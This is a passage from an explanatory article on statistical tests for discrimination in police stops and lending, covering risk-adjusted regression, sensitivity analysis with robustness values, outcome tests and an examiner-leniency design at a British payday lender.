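Controlling for every variable removed most of the disparity in frisk rates, while controlling for risk made it larger than the raw figure. The disparity grew because White pedestrians were the most likely to be armed, with an average chance of 2.7% by the model's estimate, compared with 1.5% for Black pedestrians and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians. If officers had responded only to risk, they would have frisked White pedestrians more often.

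The kitchen-sink regression also controlled for the reasons that officers gave, such as "furtive movements". Officers recorded furtive movements more often for some racial groups than others, but these were a poor guide to who had a weapon. Controlling for them made some frisks look justified when the danger to the officer did not justify them. The researchers had already left out hair and eye colour, but removing only the obvious proxies for race did not solve the problem.

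Adding strong predictors to a logistic regression tends to push an odds ratio away from 1.0, so this scale effect cannot explain the fall from 1.7 to 1.2. The latest version of the paper reports disparities in percentage points, which largely avoids the scale effect.

The police could object that risk is not the only legitimate consideration because, for example, frisks might deter more crime in some neighbourhoods than in others. Adding controls for the precinct and type of location reduced the Hispanic figure to 1.6 but hardly changed the Black one. In the latest version of the paper, Jung and colleagues instead divided the city's 76 precincts into three groups by the racial mix of the people stopped, and found broadly similar disparities in each. They warn against adding such controls without a clear reason, since each one could reintroduce included-variable bias.

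### Disparities without any use of race

These figures do not show that officers treated people differently because of race, and a simulation in the 2019 paper shows why. The researchers used the real records to estimate how likely a frisk was, given everything except race. They then generated 10 million artificial stops and used these probabilities to decide who was frisked. Race played no direct part in the decisions, but at equal risk the odds of a frisk were still 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for White pedestrians.

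The simulated officers relied on factors like furtive movements, which were recorded more often for minority pedestrians and were only weakly related to whether someone had a weapon. When the researchers ran a kitchen-sink regression on a sample of 100,000 stops, it correctly showed almost no direct discrimination but missed nearly all of the unjustified disparity. Risk-adjusted regression recovered the true figures almost exactly. The paper's latest version repeats the test on 100 simulated datasets using a linear regression. The estimates were again close to the true values, although sometimes slightly too high or too low.

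These simulations are a favourable test of the method because the analyst has essentially all the information that determined risk. They show that the method measures the right quantity when the predictions are good, but not whether the predictions are good in real data.

In a disparate impact case, American courts consider whether a policy harms one group disproportionately, whether a legitimate goal justifies it, and whether a feasible alternative would do less harm. Risk-adjusted regression is relevant to the second question. Grossman and colleagues also tested alternatives when they studied about 1.5 million stops that California police recorded in 2022. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than White people of comparable risk. The researchers then simulated policies under which officers would search everyone above a fixed level of predicted risk. Some of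 these policies would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities. Grossman and colleagues present the results as an illustration and say that proving a violation in court would require closer scrutiny of police practices.

### What changes with loans

A default on a large loan with a small down payment costs a lender more than one on a small loan with a large down payment, so the lender may sensibly treat the two applicants differently even if they are equally likely to default. An analyst could replace the risk of default with the expected profit or loss on each loan, but that requires data on costs and recoveries that few outsiders have. It is easier to add loan size and down payment as separate controls, but the test then allows for whatever weight the lender gives them, even if it is more than the likely losses justify.

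The predictions also depend on recorded factors. In the earlier example, the lender looked only at late payments. Suppose that 5% of applicants without late payments would default, compared with 20% of those with late payments. An analyst without the payment records can learn about risk only from approved loans, which the lender screened using those records.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
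| Default rate on approved loans | 7.1% | 9.6% |
| Default rate if the lender approved everyone | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| Understatement of risk | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |

The analyst's model would understate the risk in both groups, but more so in group B, because the lender turned down more of group B's risky applicants. Some of the disparity caused by the lender's legitimate caution would then look unjustified. Predicting risk from all the recorded data means the analyst doesn't have to choose which recorded variables to include, but any unrecorded variables are still missing.

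Risk-adjusted regression can also clear a lender that discriminates directly. A lender that cannot see payment records might mark down everyone in group B by exactly as much as the group's average default rate warrants. If the analyst's prediction model includes race, it makes the same adjustment. Applicants with equal predicted risk then have equal chances of approval, so *d* is zero even though the lender has used race in every decision.

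Leaving race out of the predictions would expose this lender's discrimination. It could also create a false disparity at a lender that read the payment records, because applicants with the same race-blind prediction would still differ by group in their true risk. Including race made almost no difference for the police stops because it added very little to the predictions. It could matter a great deal in lending data without payment records or credit scores, so an analyst should report the results with and without race in the predictions.

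A single coefficient can also hide disparities that vary with applicants' risk. In the New York data, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black pedestrians, but frisked high-risk Black pedestrians more often than high-risk Hispanic pedestrians. Which group fared worse overall depended on how the researchers averaged across risk levels, and Jung and colleagues knew of no rule in disparate impact law for choosing an average. A lender could similarly be harsher on group B's marginal applicants but slightly more lenient with its strongest ones. Bostic found racial differences only among marginal applicants in the Boston data, which is a reason to plot denial rates against risk for each group before reducing them to one number.

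## How strong would an unrecorded factor have to be?

A lender can object to almost any regression on the grounds that it might omit something. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the conclusion. The bias formula gives a simple version of this calculation. In the example of late payments, a missing yes-or-no factor accounts for the whole six-point gap if its effect on denial, multiplied by the difference in how common it is between the groups, equals six points.

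| How much more common the factor is in group B | Increase in the chance of denial that would explain the gap |
|---|---|
| 40 points | 15 points |
| 20 points | 30 points |
| 10 points | 60 points |
| 6 points | 100 points |

No factor can raise the chance of denial by more than 100 percentage points, so one whose prevalence differs by less than six points between the groups cannot explain the gap alone. A lender that blames recent bankruptcies would have to argue for a particular row of the table. Cinelli and Hazlett see this as the method's main advantage, because the two sides can argue about how much confounding would matter instead of whether the regression is perfect. The idea dates to at least 1959, but few researchers use it. Of the 64 papers Cinelli and Hazlett found in three leading political science journals in 2017 that clearly described a non-experimental strategy for identifying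 causes, only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

### Two shares of variation

The table is harder to use for something like job stability, which has no natural unit, or for several factors acting together. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore measure a factor's strength by its partial R-squared, the share of the remaining variation that it explains:

partial R² = (R² with the factor − R² without it) / (1 − R² without it)

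Their method needs two of these shares. The first is the share of the remaining variation in decisions that the factor explains after accounting for group and the recorded factors. In the payment example, adding late payments raises the regression's R-squared from 0.6% to 12.3%, so late payments explain about 11.8% of the remaining variation. The second is the share of the remaining variation in group membership that the factor explains after accounting for the recorded factors, which is about 4.8% for late payments.

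The bias formula then becomes:

size of bias = √[R²(decision) × R²(group) / (1 − R²(group))] × (spread of decisions / spread of group)

The spread of decisions is the standard deviation of what group and the recorded factors leave unexplained. The spread of group is the standard deviation of what the recorded factors alone leave unexplained. In the example the spreads are 0.391 and 0.5, and the square root is 0.077, so the bias is 0.06. This is the same six points as before, but the calculation no longer depends on the units of the missing factor. It also works for several unrecorded factors together, even if they affect decisions in complicated ways.

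### The robustness value

An analyst who has only a published regression table can still do most of this. The bias removes the whole gap when the square root in the formula equals

f = |t| / √(degrees of freedom)

where t is the t-statistic on group and the degrees of freedom are the number of applications minus the number of coefficients. With 1,000 applicants per group, t is about 3.43 and there are 1,998 degrees of freedom, so f is 0.077. Late payments are just strong enough.

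To summarise this in one number, Cinelli and Hazlett suppose that the missing factor explains the same share, RV, of the variation in decisions and in group. It removes the gap if RV² / (1 − RV) = f². Solving for RV gives the robustness value:

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Here RV is about 7.4%. A factor that explains less than 7.4% of the variation in both group and decisions cannot remove the gap, and one that explains more than 7.4% of both can. Late payments fit neither case because they explain less than 7.4% of the variation in group but more than 7.4% of the variation in decisions. Explaining 7.4% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27, the square root of 0.074.

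Unlike the t-statistic, the robustness value hardly depends on the number of applications. A stricter version measures how strong the unrecorded factor must be to make the gap statistically insignificant, and it does depend on sample size.

| Applicants per group | t | RV to remove the gap | RV to make it insignificant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 7.4% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
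| 10,000 | 10.8 | 7.4% | 6.1% |

Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting an extreme scenario, in which the missing factor explains all the remaining variation in decisions. In the example, such a factor would need to explain only 0.6% of the variation in group to remove the gap, but it would also have to predict every decision exactly. Few real credit factors come close to doing that. A loan officer's verdict recorded after the decision might, like the disputed "met guidelines" answer in the Boston survey. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) repeats the advice to report both numbers and adapts them to treatments that apply to whole clusters of people, such as a lending rule that a bank introduces branch by branch.

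The robustness value measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to account for the estimated gap, but it does not identify that factor or show that one exists. The lender that reads payment records, the lender that guesses from group and the prejudiced lender all have the same robustness value, because their denial rates are identical. Distinguishing them requires evidence of what each lender used to make its decisions.

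A small or zero gap needs a different calculation. The lender in the savings example penalised group B by six points, but the short regression found no gap, so its robustness value is zero. An analyst could instead calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to hide a six-point penalty. A factor that explains about 6.6% of the variation in decisions and the same share of the variation in group would be strong enough. Savings, which explain 4.3% of the variation in decisions and 9.9% of the variation in group, are also exactly strong enough. A regulator that clears a lender based on a short regression ought to know the 6.6% figure, which the usual robustness value doesn't supply.

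These formulas apply to least squares. Bank examiners typically fit logistic regressions, so an analyst would also have to fit a linear version or use a different method.

### Benchmarks from recorded factors

There is no general rule for whether 7.4% is a lot, so analysts often compare the hypothetical factor with one in their data. They argue that if an unrecorded factor as strong as the credit score could not remove the gap, the gap is probably real.

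This argument is well founded in Cinelli and Hazlett's main example, a study of whether being injured in attacks on villages in Darfur changed people's attitudes to peace. Within a village, the attackers bombed and looted more or less indiscriminately, except that they singled out women for sexual violence. An analyst can therefore argue that no hidden factor predicts who was harmed as well as gender does. Lending has no equivalent, because nobody assigned race to applicants by a process that an analyst could study, and a hidden credit factor could easily differ between groups by more than the recorded ones do.

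The usual comparison takes the recorded factor's partial R-squared values straight from the regression, which also creates a statistical problem. Suppose half of all applicants have high debts and half have late payments, and the two are unrelated overall. Applicants with neither problem have a 10% chance of denial, and each problem adds 20 percentage points. The lender ignores group, but group B makes up 10% of applicants with neither problem, 50% of those with one and 90% of those with both. Of the two problems, the data record only high debts.

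A regression on group and debts gives a false penalty of 9.5 points for group B. The hidden factor is exactly as strong as the recorded one, so a sound benchmark should show that the hidden factor could explain the whole gap.

| | Variation in group explained | Remaining variation in decisions explained | Gap it would explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debts, used as a benchmark | 16.0% | 2.7% | 7.0 points |
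| Late payments, true values | 19.0% | 4.1% | 9.5 points |

The analyst would conclude that an unrecorded factor as strong as debt would still leave 2.5 points unexplained, and might call that discrimination. The benchmark fails because the missing factor, late payments, makes high debts look less harmful than they are. Within group B, 83% of applicants without high debts have late payments, compared with 64% of those with high debts. Part of the shortfall also arises because late payments explain a larger share of the variation in group membership once debts have explained some of it.

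Cinelli and Hazlett replace this comparison with a formal bound on the bias an unrecorded factor could cause if it were as strong as a recorded one, or a given number of times as strong. This corrects the arithmetic, but the analyst still has to defend the multiple. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest using the bound when researchers can credibly claim to have measured the most important influences. That claim is doubtful for some banks, since the core variables mattered less than the others in some of the OCC examinations that Dietrich studied.

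A better benchmark is the missing factor's strength in data that record it. The 11-point gap that García and Garriga found in the public mortgage data has a robustness value of roughly 10%, based on its t-statistic of about 185 and 2.8 million applications. In Bhutta and colleagues' regressions, adding the credit score raised R-squared from 13% to 21%, so the score explained about 9% of the remaining variation in denials. If it explained the same share in García and Garriga's data, it would also have to explain about 12% of the remaining variation in race to remove the whole gap. It probably doesn't, because adding the score removed only 3.4 points of the 8.4-point gap in Bhutta and colleagues' data. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples and controls, and it covers only one of the factors missing from the public file.

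### Coefficient stability

Many economists rely on a less formal check. They add recorded factors to the regression and watch the coefficient of interest. If it barely moves, they conclude that further factors would not move it much either.

A coefficient that stays stable as variables are added is reassuring only if those variables explain a good deal of the outcome. An analyst in the payment example could add a dozen variables that have nothing to do with repayment, and the false penalty would stay at six points. Joseph Altonji, Todd Elder and Christopher Taber developed a formal version of the argument, and Emily Oster extended it. The textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis and Robustness Checks* describes Oster's approach as using changes in both the coefficient and R-squared as evidence about the bias from unrecorded factors.

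A simplified form of the method assumes that each further point of R-squared would change the gap by as much as each earlier point did. Bhutta and colleagues' results for Black applicants show how much the method's answer depends on this assumption. The calculations below start from the 2.7-point gap that remained after they added the lender to the regression, which then had an R-squared of 41%.

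| Factors used to set the rate | Rise in R-squared | Fall in the gap | R-squared at which the remaining gap would vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, loan amount and other older variables | 12 points | 3.2 points | 51% |
| Credit score | 8 points | 3.4 points | 47% |
| Loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios | 16 points | 1.8 points | 65% |
| Lender | 4 points | 0.5 points | 63% |
| All of these | 40 points | 8.9 points | 53% |

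To remove the rest of the gap, the unrecorded factors would have to explain another six points of the variation in denials if they resembled credit scores, or another 24 points if they resembled the two ratios. The underwriting software's recommendation provides a partial test of this method. Adding it to the regression raised R-squared by five points. At the average rate in the last row, that should have reduced the gap by about 1.1 points, but the gap fell by 0.4.

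The method would have done worse for Asian applicants, whose gap grew when the researchers added the older variables and then shrank as they added the others. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) cautions that the bias from recorded factors need not reveal the bias from unrecorded ones. An analyst who infers one from the other needs a separate argument, such as evidence that the data contain a fairly random selection of the factors the lender considered. The public HMDA data clearly don't, because they leave out some of the most predictive factors.

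There is also no agreed definition of "equally important". *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that researchers can define the relative importance of recorded and unrecorded variables in many ways, each leading to a different robustness check. A lender's expert and a regulator's expert could both choose reasonable definitions and reach different answers. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2022), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias*, add that earlier methods can give the wrong conclusion about robustness when the recorded controls are correlated with the omitted factors. They nearly always are in lending, where credit scores, for instance, partly summarize the payment history that the public data omit.

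### Sensitivity analysis with machine learning

Machine-learning estimators can fit patterns that a straight line misses, such as the jump in denials at a 50% debt ratio, even if the analyst doesn't specify them in advance. They still can't adjust for a factor that the data don't contain.

According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues have generalised Cinelli and Hazlett's approach to settings with no assumed equation. The analyst still has to judge how much an unrecorded factor could help explain the outcome and how strongly it is related to group, but now relative to the best prediction that the recorded data allow. For a lender with sharp cutoffs, this separates the error caused by a poor equation from the error caused by missing data. A more flexible model may shrink or enlarge the estimated gap between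 groups, and the analyst still has to make the same kind of argument about unrecorded factors as before.

### Errors in predicted risk

Risk-adjusted regression, which compares people who pose equal predicted risk, needs its own version of sensitivity analysis because the predictions may be wrong if the decision-maker saw something that the analyst did not. In the 2019 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues adapted a method that Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin published in 1983. The analyst assumes there is one hidden yes-or-no factor, then chooses how common it is in each group and how much it changes the odds of the decision and of the outcome.

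Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants with identical recorded data, and 8% of the approved borrowers default. Suppose also that half of the applicants have a steady job, which the data omit, and that a steady job triples both the odds of approval and the odds of repayment. The approval rates must then be 81% for applicants with a steady job and 59% for the others, so 58% of the approved borrowers have a steady job. To match the observed 8%, the default rates must be 4.6% with a steady job and 12.7% without. At these rates, 10.1% of the denied applicants would have defaulted, whereas the analyst's model, which was fitted to approved loans, would have predicted 8%.

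The analyst corrects everyone's risk in this way, refits the regression and records the new disparity. Repeating this for many combinations of assumptions gives a range of disparities.

For the New York police stops, Jung and colleagues considered an unrecorded factor that could apply to anywhere from none to all of the people in each racial group, and could raise the odds of a frisk and of finding a weapon by up to three times. In every case, Black and Hispanic pedestrians were still more likely to be frisked than White pedestrians of equal risk. The result also held when they allowed frisk policies to vary by location.

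The researchers chose the limit of three by experiment. They took simulated stops for which they knew the true disparity, deleted 20 variables describing the circumstances of each stop, and found that the range still easily contained the true disparity. However, the deleted variables had little effect on the estimates. Some were poor predictors of who had a weapon, and others were informative but rare. The experiment shows that the limit covers factors like those on the police form. An officer may have responded to something more informative that the form does not record, and deleting recorded variables cannot show how strong that factor would be. The method also assumes that the hidden factor never raises the risk of a weapon while making a frisk less likely.

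The later version of the paper replaces these assumptions with a single number, the average absolute difference between people's true and estimated risks. Jung and colleagues calculate the largest and smallest disparities possible for a given average error. They exclude any set of risks that contradicts the known share of frisked people in each group who had a weapon. The analyst no longer has to describe the hidden factor, and a policymaker can understand the number without knowing what an odds ratio is.

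Cinelli and Hazlett's method shows what happens if the analyst adds true risk to a regression that already contains estimated risk. The aim here, however, is to replace estimated risk with true risk. The two give the same answer only if estimated risk has no remaining connection with decisions once true risk is known. Police officers who give too much weight to furtive movements would break that condition, and this is the kind of behaviour the test is meant to find.

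In a simulation of severe confounding, the average error was 0.7 percentage points, more than 40% of the average risk of 1.7%. The citywide disparities were more robust to an error of this size than the estimates for separate groups of precincts. In the precincts where officers stopped the fewest White people, such an error could have reversed the sign of the disparity or hidden a disparity about ten times as large as the estimate.

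An error in estimated risk that would be severe in a study of police frisks may be ordinary in lending. In the payment example, an analyst without the payment records would predict the same default risk for everyone in a group, although the true risk is 5% for some applicants and 20% for others. The average error would be 5.6 points, or 59% of the average default rate. An auditor who used the 40% figure from the police study would therefore understate the uncertainty in the result.

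All of these methods also take the set of cases as given. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) discusses an earlier study that applied Cinelli and Hazlett's tools only to police encounters that led to a stop. If officers were biased in deciding whom to stop, the study could understate discrimination no matter how robust its results were to unrecorded factors. A mortgage lender that discourages people from applying creates the same problem, which a high robustness value among applicants does not solve.

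## Which tests do not need every factor to be recorded?

Sensitivity analysis still leaves a lender and its critics arguing about how strong an unrecorded factor could be. Researchers have tried to avoid this argument by studying how loans performed, because whatever the lender knew about its applicants already affected who got a loan. They have also used random assignment, which balances unrecorded factors as well as recorded ones.

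### Becker's outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing groups' repayment rates instead of their approval rates, which is called an outcome test. Suppose a lender accepts White applicants who have at least an 80% chance of repaying but requires at least 90% from Black applicants. If the two groups are otherwise alike, its Black borrowers will repay more often, because it rejected Black applicants whose chance was between 80% and 90%. Becker treated a higher repayment rate in one group as evidence that the lender held that group to a higher standard. The analyst needs to know only each borrower's group and whether they repaid.

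The outcome test can fail because a lender's standard concerns its marginal borrowers, the weakest applicants it will accept, while a repayment rate is an average over all its borrowers. Jung and colleagues give an example in which White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. If a lender ignores race and approves everyone with at least a 90% chance, 95% of its White borrowers and 99% of its Black borrowers will repay. The outcome test would wrongly indicate that the lender held Black applicants to a higher standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

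No applicant in the example is close to the cutoff. If the lender had required 97% from Black applicants and 90% from White ones, it would have approved exactly the same people, so nobody can tell from these loans which rule it used. An earlier remedy, the threshold test, estimates each group's distribution of risk and its cutoff together. Jung and colleagues point out that the test's estimates depend partly on the shapes the analyst assumes for those distributions.

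Averages can also hide discrimination. Suppose half of group A's applicants have a 99% chance of repaying and half have a 91% chance, while group B's applicants have either a 95% or a 91% chance. A lender that requires 90% from group A and 94% from group B approves everyone in group A but only the applicants with a 95% chance in group B. Approved applicants in both groups repay 95% of the time, so the lender passes the test, even though it rejected group B applicants with a 91% chance and approved group A applicants with the same chance.

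Comparing profits instead of defaults can help if the lender sets a separate interest rate for each borrower. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a lender should aim for the same expected return on every loan, which would make the average and marginal returns equal. The averaging problem comes back if the lender wants a higher return on riskier loans.

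Becker's test detects only prejudice and false beliefs, which lead a lender to give up good loans. Even a perfect comparison of marginal borrowers would miss direct discrimination by a lender that uses group membership to predict repayment accurately, because its marginal borrowers from both groups would be equally likely to repay.

### Default rates and the Boston study

In 1993 Becker and two writers in the popular press used default rates to criticize the Boston Fed study, which had found a racial gap in mortgage denials even after controlling for many previously omitted factors. They argued that the study had not properly controlled for the profitability of each loan. They reasoned that if lenders were rejecting good minority applicants, the minority borrowers they accepted should have defaulted less often than White borrowers. Other research found no sign of this. According to Dobbie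 and colleagues, earlier American studies found that Black mortgage borrowers defaulted, if anything, slightly more often than White borrowers with similar recorded characteristics.

Tootell, who had co-written the Boston study, replied that average default rates cannot show whether lenders discriminate unless approved borrowers in both groups have the same spread of creditworthiness. The spreads clearly differed in the Boston data, because a much larger share of minority applicants had weak credit. Suppose a lender again requires an 80% chance of repayment from White applicants and 90% from Black applicants. Nine in ten of its White borrowers have a 98% chance of repaying and the rest have an 82% chance, while all its Black borrowers have a 92% chance. Black borrowers then default 8% of the time and White borrowers only 3.6%, even though the lender has rejected Black applicants who were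 safer than some of the White applicants it accepted.

Tootell added that a lender can discriminate without holding each minority applicant to a higher standard. A lender that avoids minority neighbourhoods turns down good applications there, but its White and minority borrowers elsewhere may default at the same rate.

Controlling for creditworthiness does not fix the comparison of default rates. Suppose an analyst studying the lender with the two cutoffs knows every applicant's exact chance of repaying. Black and White borrowers who each have a 92% chance will repay equally often, so a regression of default on race and creditworthiness gives a race coefficient of zero. The lender discriminated against Black applicants with chances between 80% and 90% by rejecting them, so none of them appears in the data on approved loans.

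James Berkovec and colleagues tried to solve this problem in 1994 by assuming that lenders see something that researchers do not. Suppose applicants who look identical in the data actually have either an 85% or a 95% chance of repaying, in equal numbers, and the lender can tell which. With the same two cutoffs, the lender accepts both kinds of White applicant, who repay 90% of the time on average, but only the stronger Black applicants, who repay 95% of the time. The double standard now produces a five-point gap in repayment rates. Unlike a regression of denials, which requires complete data, this kind of outcome test therefore works only if the data omit something important.

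Tootell (1996), in *Can Studies of Application Denials and Mortgage Defaults Uncover Taste-Based Discrimination?*, accepted that this could work but thought it fragile. If the hidden factor varies little, too few borrowers reveal the double standard for a test to detect it. A real difference in risk can also cancel the gap in repayment rates. Suppose some Black applicants have an 80% chance of repaying and others 90%, in each case five points lower than White applicants with the same file. The lender knows this and accepts only the Black applicants with a 90% chance. Borrowers in both groups then repay 90% of the time, but the rejected Black applicants had an 80% chance, which would have been enough for a White applicant.

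Tootell's arithmetic argument means that the default rates are not evidence against the study, but it does not show that the study recorded every factor. Tootell concluded that studying denials is only "marginally better", and that much of the dispute was really about omitted variables.

### Combining approval and repayment rates

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* proposes a more reliable version of the outcome test. It requires two signs of discrimination instead of one: the lender approves a smaller share of a group's applicants, and the group's borrowers repay more often. If only one sign is present, the result is inconclusive. The test uses only each applicant's group, the lender's decision and whether borrowers repaid, so it doesn't depend on a complete list of control variables.

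The test does need an assumption about risk. Imagine sorting all applicants by the lender's best estimate of their chance of repaying. As that chance rises, the share of applicants from group B must either keep falling or keep rising. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. An invented set of 100 applicants from each group satisfies it:

| Chance of repaying | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Share from group B |
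|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| 75% | 20 | 30 | 60% |
| 85% | 30 | 24 | 44% |
| 95% | 40 | 6 | 13% |

Under this assumption, one group is stronger throughout. If the lender applies the same cutoff to everyone, the stronger group will have both the higher approval rate and the higher repayment rate. So if group B has a lower approval rate but a higher repayment rate, the lender must have set a higher cutoff for group B. A single cutoff could explain B's lower approval rate only if B were the weaker group, and its higher repayment rate only if B were the stronger one. The analyst can draw this conclusion without knowing which group is stronger.

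The guarantee applies only when the test reaches a conclusion. Suppose the lender requires a 70% chance of repayment from group A. It approves 90 of the 100 applicants, and 87.2% of them repay. The result of the test depends on what it requires from group B:

| Cutoff for group B | Group B approved | Group B borrowers who repay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 81.0% | Inconclusive |
| 80% | 30% | 87.0% | Inconclusive |
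| 90% | 6% | 95.0% | Discrimination against group B |

In the second row, the lender halves group B's loans by applying a stricter standard, but the test does not detect it. Group B's applicants were much weaker to begin with, so a moderately higher cutoff only raises the group's repayment rate to about that of group A. The researchers acknowledge this weakness, which matters in mortgage lending because average credit records differ so much by race. If Black applicants are approved less often than White applicants, and Black borrowers default at least as often as White borrowers, the test will be inconclusive for American mortgages, whether or not lenders discriminate.

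The test can also be wrong if the assumption fails. In an example from the 2024 version of the paper, a lender applies the same 50% cutoff to the estimated chance of repayment in two groups. It approves 50% of one group, whose borrowers repay 62% of the time, and 38% of the other, whose borrowers repay 67% of the time. The test falsely finds discrimination against the second group. This happens because the lender can separate good risks from bad more easily in that group, so the applicants' estimated chances of repaying are more spread out. Such a difference could arise in practice if one group had longer credit histories.

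To see how often the assumption holds, the researchers estimated risk for applicants to an online lender, defendants awaiting court proceedings, pedestrians stopped by police and applicants to law school. The assumption held approximately in all four settings. The risk estimates are imperfect, since the lending data include repayment only for people who received loans. The researchers then simulated decisions using many combinations of cutoffs for Black and White people. When the combined test found discrimination, it nearly always identified the right group. The ordinary outcome test often found discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-maker had favoured.

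The researchers also applied both tests to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. The signs of discrimination are reversed here, with officers searching a group more often but finding illegal items in a smaller share of the searches. The combined test indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test implied that about a third of the agencies had searched White people on weaker evidence than Black people. The researchers thought this implausible given earlier studies of policing, but the records were too incomplete for them to check the assumption directly.

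A positive result does not show how large the discrimination is or whether the lender intended it. A bank that consistently underestimates one group's chances of repaying in effect applies a higher cutoff to that group, even if it means to treat everyone alike. A lender that used group membership to estimate risk accurately would again pass, because the test counts group membership as information the lender may use.

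### Comparing marginal applicants

Dobbie and colleagues measured the marginal borrowers directly, at a British company that made small, expensive loans to people with poor credit. The average first loan was about £290, with an annual interest rate of 663%. The company had 24 branches and used a rotation system to assign each new applicant to a loan examiner. Examiners could approve or reject an applicant but could not change the loan's amount, interest rate or repayment schedule.

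Some examiners were much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient and a strict examiner each see 100 applicants. The lenient one makes 70 loans that earn the company £16,000 in total, and the strict one makes 60 loans that earn £14,000. Because the rotation system assigned the applicants, the two groups should be alike on average in every respect, including anything an examiner noticed but didn't record. The ten marginal loans, which only the lenient examiner would make, therefore account for the extra £2,000, or £200 each.

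The analyst repeats the calculation for another group. If the marginal loans to immigrants earned £700 each, examiners would be rejecting immigrants who were more profitable than the native-born applicants they accepted. Economists call this method an instrumental variable design, with the examiner's leniency as the instrument.

The study covered 45,507 first-time applicants and 254 examiners between May 2012 and December 2014. Its main measure of profit was the total a borrower paid the company minus the total the company lent them, including later loans. Default on the first loan would have been a poor measure of profit. About 35% of first loans ended in default, but the average borrower still brought in £267, largely because many borrowed again.

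| Comparison | Extra profit from the marginal borrower | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrant instead of native-born | £570 | £230 to £910 |
| Older instead of younger | £348 | £28 to £668 |
| Female instead of male | −£10 | −£262 to £241 |

The company could have earned more by accepting more immigrants and older people, which is Becker's sign of bias. The evidence is stronger for immigrants, because the interval for older applicants almost reaches zero. The interval for women is too wide to rule out a sizeable bias in either direction. A conventional comparison of average borrowers gave much smaller gaps of £102 for immigrants and £88 for older applicants. It also suggested a bias against women, which the marginal comparison did not support.

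### Why the examiners turned away profitable borrowers

Dobbie and colleagues attribute the bias to the examiners' pay. Examiners received a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than other borrowers who were equally profitable in the long run, possibly because they had less cash to cover an unexpected bill. An examiner who cared only about the bonus would therefore reject some immigrants and older applicants.

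The examiners' decisions fit this explanation. The second most lenient fifth of examiners had a rejection rate 8.5 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth. The extra rejections reduced the default rate by 2.3 points, but they also reduced profit by £29 per applicant, more than rejecting people at random would have.

Among marginal applicants, Dobbie and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in early default, and concluded that prejudice and false stereotypes did not affect the decisions. That conclusion is too firm for older applicants. The marginal older borrower was 14 percentage points less likely to default than the marginal younger one, with a 95% interval from 35 points less likely to 6 points more likely. Examiners may therefore have held older people to a higher standard even as measured by early default, which determined the examiners' pay.

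If the bonus explains the results, the case looks more like indirect than direct discrimination, since a neutral pay scheme led examiners to reject good applicants from particular groups. The profit figures alone are not enough to tell whether the cause was the bonus or prejudice.

### What the examiner comparison assumes

The design does not require the data to record every factor, but it does rely on several other assumptions. One is that chance determines which examiner an applicant sees. Dobbie and colleagues checked this and found that applicants' recorded characteristics did not jointly predict the examiner's leniency. A bank that gave its hardest cases to its most experienced staff would fail this check, and the method would not work there.

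The examiner must also affect profit only through the decision to lend. That is plausible here because examiners met each applicant once, could not change the loan's terms and could not legally give advice. It would be less plausible at a bank where the same employee helped the customer for years afterwards.

Another assumption is that a lenient examiner would accept anyone a strict one accepts. Suppose one examiner prefers applicants with steady jobs and another prefers those with long credit histories. The more lenient examiner would reject some applicants the other accepts, so the difference in their profits would no longer come only from the extra loans. Dobbie and colleagues found that examiners who were lenient with one type of applicant tended to be lenient with others, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it.

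Differences between examiners could also explain a gap in profitability between the groups. Immigrants saw only examiners of the same background, while native-born applicants could see anyone in the branch. If the examiners who saw immigrants were stricter with everybody, marginal immigrants would be more profitable than marginal native-born applicants even if each examiner applied the same standard to everyone. Dobbie and colleagues report that individual examiners had similar weights in the estimates for both groups, which makes this explanation less likely.

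Serving the two groups must also cost the company about the same, because the profit figures leave out the cost of making and servicing each loan. Lending to immigrants or older people might also carry more financial risk, so the researchers discounted the profits from these groups more heavily. The evidence of bias remained even with a discount rate 50 percentage points higher. Some other versions of the analysis gave similar estimates that were less precise and no longer statistically significant.

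### Matched applicants and random names

A researcher can also create the applicants. In a paired test, two trained people with matching financial details visit the same lender and ask about a loan. In a written test, the researcher sends enquiries that are identical except for a name that suggests the sender's race or sex. In research with in-person and written tests, loan officers treated fictitious Black and Hispanic mortgage applicants worse than identical White ones. Dobbie and colleagues cite Ross and colleagues (2008) and Hanson and colleagues (2016) as examples of this research.

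Such a test needs no list of credit factors because, under the bias formula, omitting a factor causes no bias when the groups do not differ in it. If the researcher writes the same income and credit score into every enquiry, the groups do not differ in those factors. If the enquiries vary, the researcher can assign the names at random, so that any remaining differences are due to chance. Random assignment also balances, on average, things the researcher cannot control, such as how busy the recipients are on the day.

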